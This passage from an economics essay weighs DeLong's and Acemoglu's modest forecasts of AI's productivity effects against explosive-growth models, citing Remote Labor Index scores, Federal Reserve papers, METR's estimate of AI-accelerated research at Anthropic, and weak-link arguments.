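These inputs describe the models of 2023 and 2024, but DeLong makes them sound more current. He writes that about 5% of tasks are "currently profitable to automate with existing AI systems". According to MIT Sloan's summary, Acemoglu meant the share that AI could profitably perform within ten years. If 5% were already profitable in 2025, the share would presumably be higher by the end of the decade.

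The result depends almost entirely on the two inputs. If AI affected 40% of tasks and cut their cost by 30%, the gain would be 12% over ten years, or about 1.1 percentage points a year, which is about 17 times Acemoglu's figure. Economists who accept the formula can therefore disagree widely about the result. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), for example, keeps Acemoglu's two factors but covers a wider range of affected occupations.

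The larger inputs would raise growth from 2% a year to about 3%, a very big change by historical standards but far below explosive growth. Even halving the cost of every task in the economy would only double output from the same resources, which over ten years is about 7% a year. The formula counts savings on existing tasks but leaves out faster research, the main route to explosive growth in the forecasts. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much cheaper AI will make today's work, but it doesn't show whether AI will speed up invention.

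### Forty per cent of freelance projects

AI models can do much more paid work now than when Acemoglu chose his inputs. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that human professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median completion time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional did. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

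In October 2025, the best agent had a pass rate of 2.5% on projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Part of the rise came from a better setup around the model. In the July test, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. That budget matters for Acemoglu's second input, because an agent that spent the full $150 on a $200 project would save only a quarter of the cost, not counting the cost of checking its work.

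The index measures how often an agent can finish a certain kind of project alone, not the share of jobs or of the economy that AI can take over. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require talking to a client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Their projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

The research group Epoch AI got more modest results when it tested the models on its own regular work, including graphic design and research planning. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the leading models met 65% of the marking criteria on average. Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An assistant that gets two-thirds of a job right may save a lot of time, but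 it may save very little if an expert is needed to find the other third.

Still, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with an estimate that fixes the affected share at about 5% for a decade. DeLong could defend a low GDP estimate by pointing to delay or consumer surplus, but he can no longer rely on Acemoglu's inputs alone.

### Who gains from the investment boom

DeLong thinks the largest spenders on AI are investing so much, despite the modest benefits he expects, to protect their existing businesses. DeLong (2025), in *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse*, argued that Google, Facebook and Amazon fear that a company such as OpenAI will use a chatbot to get between them and their customers, so they will spend whatever it takes and provide AI "for essentially free". Microsoft did the same to Netscape in the 1990s, when it gave its own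 browser away with Windows.

In that case users gain and many investors lose. A crash would leave behind data centres, better power grids and a lot of open-source software for others to use. The gain to users also supports his GDP forecast, because a free service mostly produces consumer surplus, which GDP does not count. High spending is then weak evidence that companies expect high productivity, since a company will pay a lot to keep a monopoly.

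### What the American data show

The fullest check on DeLong's forecast is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues. It came out on 12 November 2026, but they had finished most of the analysis in June.

They found that plans for new data centres came to more than $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024, according to a summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界, *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). About half of the spending goes on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to make a separate estimate. He put the effect of the building boom at only about 0.3% of GDP, or 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. These figures measure extra demand and don't show whether AI makes anyone more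 productive.

More than 40% of workers use AI at work, but only about 10% use it every day. The Census Bureau's survey finds that about 20% of firms use it. Other surveys, with different questions and samples, find 58% to 78%.

Carollo and colleagues concluded that AI's effects on productivity "appear to be small so far". American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. Furman sees signs of a small gain "if you squint". DeLong was right about the first three and a half years after ChatGPT. But the staff paper predicts large and lasting effects later, and most of its analysis predates the model that scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

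The revenue of companies that make AI models has grown extremely fast, which fits DeLong's account of the boom less well, because it means many customers are paying for something he expected to be nearly free. These companies can still lose a lot of money while their revenue grows. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because companies charge for new AI features. If statisticians miss the improvement in the software, they will record the higher price as inflation, which is similar to his Amazon example.

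Other explanations fit the small effect as well as his do. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, another Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that experiments usually measure a single task. If writing code is 30% of the work of releasing a program and AI halves that part, the whole job shrinks by only 15%, and testing or approval may then limit how quickly the program is released. Connecting AI to a firm's own systems is also expensive, and the official figures do not fully capture what firms invest in reorganising themselves.

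*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American executives, who perceived larger gains from AI than were measured. The gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Acemoglu's formula is based on cost savings, so it would miss much of the gain.

These explanations lead to different expectations. If firms are slow to reorganise, productivity should accelerate once they do. If some tasks are hard to automate, growth depends on how soon AI can do them. If the models are not very useful outside a few professions, the figures will stay flat. Soto and colleagues suggest watching the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and professional services. Productivity already grows faster there than elsewhere, but the trends have been fairly steady. A widening gap would be early evidence that AI is raising measured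 productivity, though consumer surplus could grow a lot even if the gap stayed steady.

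## Explosive-growth forecasts and their replies to objections like DeLong's

Forecasts of explosive growth start from the idea that AI could speed up research, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out. The best-known is Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Davidson considered whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times its present pace, before 2100. He concluded that this was "plausible but far from certain", and that long-run stagnation was plausible too.

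### More people, more ideas

Davidson's account of the past starts with Malthus, as DeLong's does. Better ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Each round of this loop came faster than the last, so growth accelerated over thousands of years. Then, around 1880, people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they got richer. More output no longer meant more people, and growth stopped accelerating.

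DeLong treats 2% annual growth as the pace that modern invention delivers. Davidson attributes that pace to exponential growth in the number of researchers offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If he is right, 150 years of steady growth is weak evidence about the effect of a sudden jump in the supply of researchers. The timing does not quite fit, because world population growth did not peak until the 1960s.

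AI could restore the loop. Companies can't use their profits to create more people, but they can buy more computers. If AI systems can do people's work in production and research, more output would again lead to more workers and more ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard equation for the production of ideas:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research input)^λ ÷ (technology)^φ

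Here λ measures how much extra research helps, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If research input doubles, technology can rise by a factor of 2^(λ/φ) before its growth falls back to the old rate. Estimates for the American economy put λ/φ at about 0.32, so doubling research input eventually improves technology by about 25%.

Output is technology × capital^β, and growth accelerates when

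λ/φ + β > 1

Above that line, doubling everything that output can buy more than doubles output. That leaves proportionally more to invest in the next round, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Today, output can buy machines but not workers, and β is about 0.3. If AI workers count as capital, β could be close to 1.

| Case | β | λ/φ + β | Output after capital and research double |
|---|---|---|---|
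| People do the work | 0.30 | 0.62 | × 1.54 |
| Break-even | 0.68 | 1.00 | × 2.00 |
| AI can do all the work | 1.00 | 1.32 | × 2.50 |

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could pass 30% a year without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough to build. They calculate a cost of about $15,000 per AI worker from estimates of the brain's computing power and the price of hardware. At that price, an economy that saves a fifth of its income would grow by more than 30% a year. They assume that the software is as efficient as the human brain and that AI can replace the average worker. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

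Both works are older than DeLong's 2025 and 2026 posts on AI, so they answer his type of argument and not him.

### Can growth rise tenfold again?

Annual world economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Extending the pattern gives 30% growth within decades. A curve fitted to data since 10,000 BCE has output reaching infinity by 2047. Davidson does not believe this forecast, but he thinks the history makes it hard to rule out another acceleration.

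The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed the report, thought these ratios were misleading. Nobody knows the ancient growth rate well. If it was 0.03% rather than 0.3%, growth has already risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He thought history showed only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. DeLong's figures have the same problem, because his estimates for the Industrial Revolution vary so much.

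Jones also calculated that 30% annual growth would make people about 700 times richer after 25 years, which he rounds up to 1,000. American income today is only about 100 times the level at which people starve.

Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. One points out that growth has already risen tenfold. The other replies that history shows a rise of only 0.3 points, and that 3% would fit centuries of progress into a decade. The second economist sounds sensible but turns out to be wrong. The example is a reason not to dismiss 30% growth out of hand, which is all Davidson wanted from it. It gives no reason to expect 30%, because we know the outcome only for the acceleration that has already happened.

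Davidson also suggested that people could get much richer without new kinds of goods. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average world output per head is about $10,000. Bringing everyone to that level of consumption in 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year. Davidson thought this would need little new infrastructure. That is hard to believe, because rich people spend a good deal on large houses, desirable land and other people's time.

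In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu pointed out that double-digit growth has happened many times, in poorer countries catching up with richer ones. That shows an economy can build and reorganise that fast. But those countries were adopting techniques that already existed, whereas the leading economies would have to invent new ones.

In 2022 the AI researcher Mohammad Bavarian predicted that American growth could pass 20% within ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) replied that, as DeLong stresses, the revolution that began around 1870 produced an entirely different world in fifty years without any extreme growth figures. On Davidson's theory, electricity and cars changed how people lived but did not cause explosive growth because nobody could use them to build more researchers. Whether AI could be used that way depends on what kind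 of thing AI is.

### More brains or better tools

Matthew Yglesias presented the case for recursive self-improvement in February 2026. He wrote that people at AI companies expect AI to help build the next AI, so they expect a far bigger jump from GPT-5 to a GPT-7 in 2031 than from GPT-3 to GPT-5. If they are right, arguments about the quality of today's models hardly matter.

DeLong answered with 75,000 years of history. Individual people have not become much cleverer, he wrote, but each generation has stood on a taller pile of other people's knowledge. He explained the quickening pace of progress by growth in three things:

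- the number of "currently thinking brains"
- the accessible store of knowledge
- the power of the tools for getting at it

This is close to Davidson's loop, but DeLong differs from Davidson in putting AI only in the third group. DeLong also compared the mood around AI to the enthusiasm for cryptocurrency. He thought AI would matter more than cryptocurrency, but saw no evidence that it was rapidly overturning society.

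DeLong described current models as part of a long line of tools, which does not quite answer Yglesias's point about future models. DeLong did not argue that AI cannot do AI research, and his list of tools implies that a powerful enough one should speed up progress. In the equation, a tool that lets each researcher do ten times as much has the same effect as ten times as many researchers.

The distinction depends on whether AI leaves any work for people. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, and AI can do nine days of that work instantly. Research goes ten times as fast, but making the AI better at its share can't speed it up further, because the researcher still needs a day for the rest. AI is then a tool, and the number of people limits how much research gets done. If AI can do the remaining work too, more computers mean more research without more people, and AI counts as more brains.

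In a RAND analysis, growth is on average 3.8 percentage points a year higher in an "Agent World", where AI can completely replace workers, than in a "Tool World", where it only assists them. The median difference is 2.6 points. RAND treats this as an upper bound on the benefits. The difference is very large, but much too small for explosive growth.

### What happened inside Anthropic

The best evidence on AI-assisted research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

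Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. METR's estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main reasons for METR's conclusions.

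Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help the researchers must be getting. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have improved two to three times as fast as before.
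2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grew no faster, the effective labour must have risen by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, and self-reports are a weak check on it.

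Her calculation partly supports both sides. A tenfold rise in research labour is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are a modest workflow aid. But that rise only doubled the pace of progress, because experiments still needed computing power and ideas got harder to find. Both obstacles would also slow research in other fields, often by more, since a drug trial takes far longer than a test of a new algorithm.

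By DeLong's definition, AI may still have been a tool. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR understands AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR of signs that this could change soon, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Some close observers had expected much less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

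So calling AI a tool does not rule out a fast acceleration in AI research. Whether faster AI research would make the whole economy grow faster is a separate question. Benjamin Jones pointed out in his review that the number of calculations a dollar buys had already been growing by more than 30% a year for decades, while American productivity growth, if anything, slowed.

### Weak links

His explanation was that things take up a smaller share of spending when they become cheap, as artificial light did in DeLong and Summers's example. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Agriculture used to be about half of American GDP and is now about 2%, so doubling its productivity again would barely raise GDP. People spend a growing share of their money on things they still want and cannot yet make cheaply.

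DeLong's one-fifth rule can illustrate this. Suppose people need the goods of the fast fifth and the slow four-fifths in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. Making one bundle of goods at first takes 0.8 units of work for the slow part and 0.2 for the fast part. After a generation the slow part is 1.25 times as productive and the fast part five times, so a bundle takes 0.8/1.25 + 0.2/5 = 0.68 units. Productivity rises by a factor of

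1 ÷ 0.68 = 1.47

DeLong's simple average gave a factor of 2. Even if the fast fifth became free, the factor would be only 1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56, because the slow part limits it.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-authored earlier work with Benjamin Jones, has built a general model of weak links.

He thinks AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era", but expects it to have only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. According to the blog Conversable Economist's (2026) summary of his 2026 article, AI that replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, raises GDP by only 19%.

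A standard formula shows where a figure like that can come from. If a share *s* of inputs becomes unlimited and the rest stay fixed, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the economy can use more of one input to make up for a shortage of another. With *s* at one half and σ at 0.2, the factor is 2^0.25, or 1.19. With σ at 0.5, the same AI would double GDP. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on a number that economists have to estimate from past technologies.

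*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, projects that output will be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), weak links are the main reason economists' forecasts are so far below those of AI researchers and company heads.

The forecasters reply that the limit disappears if AI and robots can do every task, because no remaining task would hold back the others. In the fixed-proportions example, AI does part of today's work for free, and everyone it displaces moves to the remaining work. The example shows how much depends on the last few tasks.

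| Share of work AI does for free | Output multiplies by | Yearly growth if this takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7% |
| 80% | 5 | 17% |
| 95% | 20 | 35% |

Growth of 30% a year for ten years would multiply output by about 14, so AI would have to take over roughly 93% of the work. Investment can reduce that share, because the extra output pays for more AI workers. In a simulation by Epoch AI, growth could pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, though growth above 30% required automating 50% to 70% of tasks. The result surprised Epoch's researchers, and they rejected the model's near-term default numbers as implausible.

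Benjamin Jones doubted that even full automation would be enough for explosive growth. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town faster, and may cause traffic jams. Someone would have to invent a faster way to travel, and invention needs experiments, some of which are slow. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people or robots to build one.

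Davidson answered that output could rise a great deal before such limits mattered. AIs with expert knowledge could supply as much medical advice, teaching and therapy as people wanted, and could guide plumbers and factory workers in real time. This argument is convincing for a large one-time gain but less so for growth that stays at 30%, since Davidson agrees that these services would matter less to GDP as they became plentiful.

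### Very capable AI and 5% growth

Someone can reject both explosive growth and nearly everything DeLong says about the models. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, but they call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

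They recommend thinking first about how much richer people will become, and only then about growth rates. Being twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, but takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

Moll and Imas agree that a textbook model can produce explosive growth. They argue that it would take five things in practice:

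- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- Someone can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy a lot of value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The second condition restates the weak-link argument and covers messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services people want from another person. The fifth may be stricter than necessary, because Erdil and Besiroglu get growth above 30% without technical progress if AI workers are cheap and can do everything. The first two conditions are harder to do without.

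Anthropic has an interest in people believing that AI is powerful, but its own economists do not treat double-digit growth as the only likely outcome. Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* for the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm. In their model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. The "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" scenarios assume different paths for AI's capabilities. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. According to Moll and Imas, growth also stays well within single digits in the substantial scenario and reaches double digits only in the extreme one.

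Moll has also bet on his view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms, agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American real GDP per head rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so their side has a positive expected return if the chance of such a year is above 20%.
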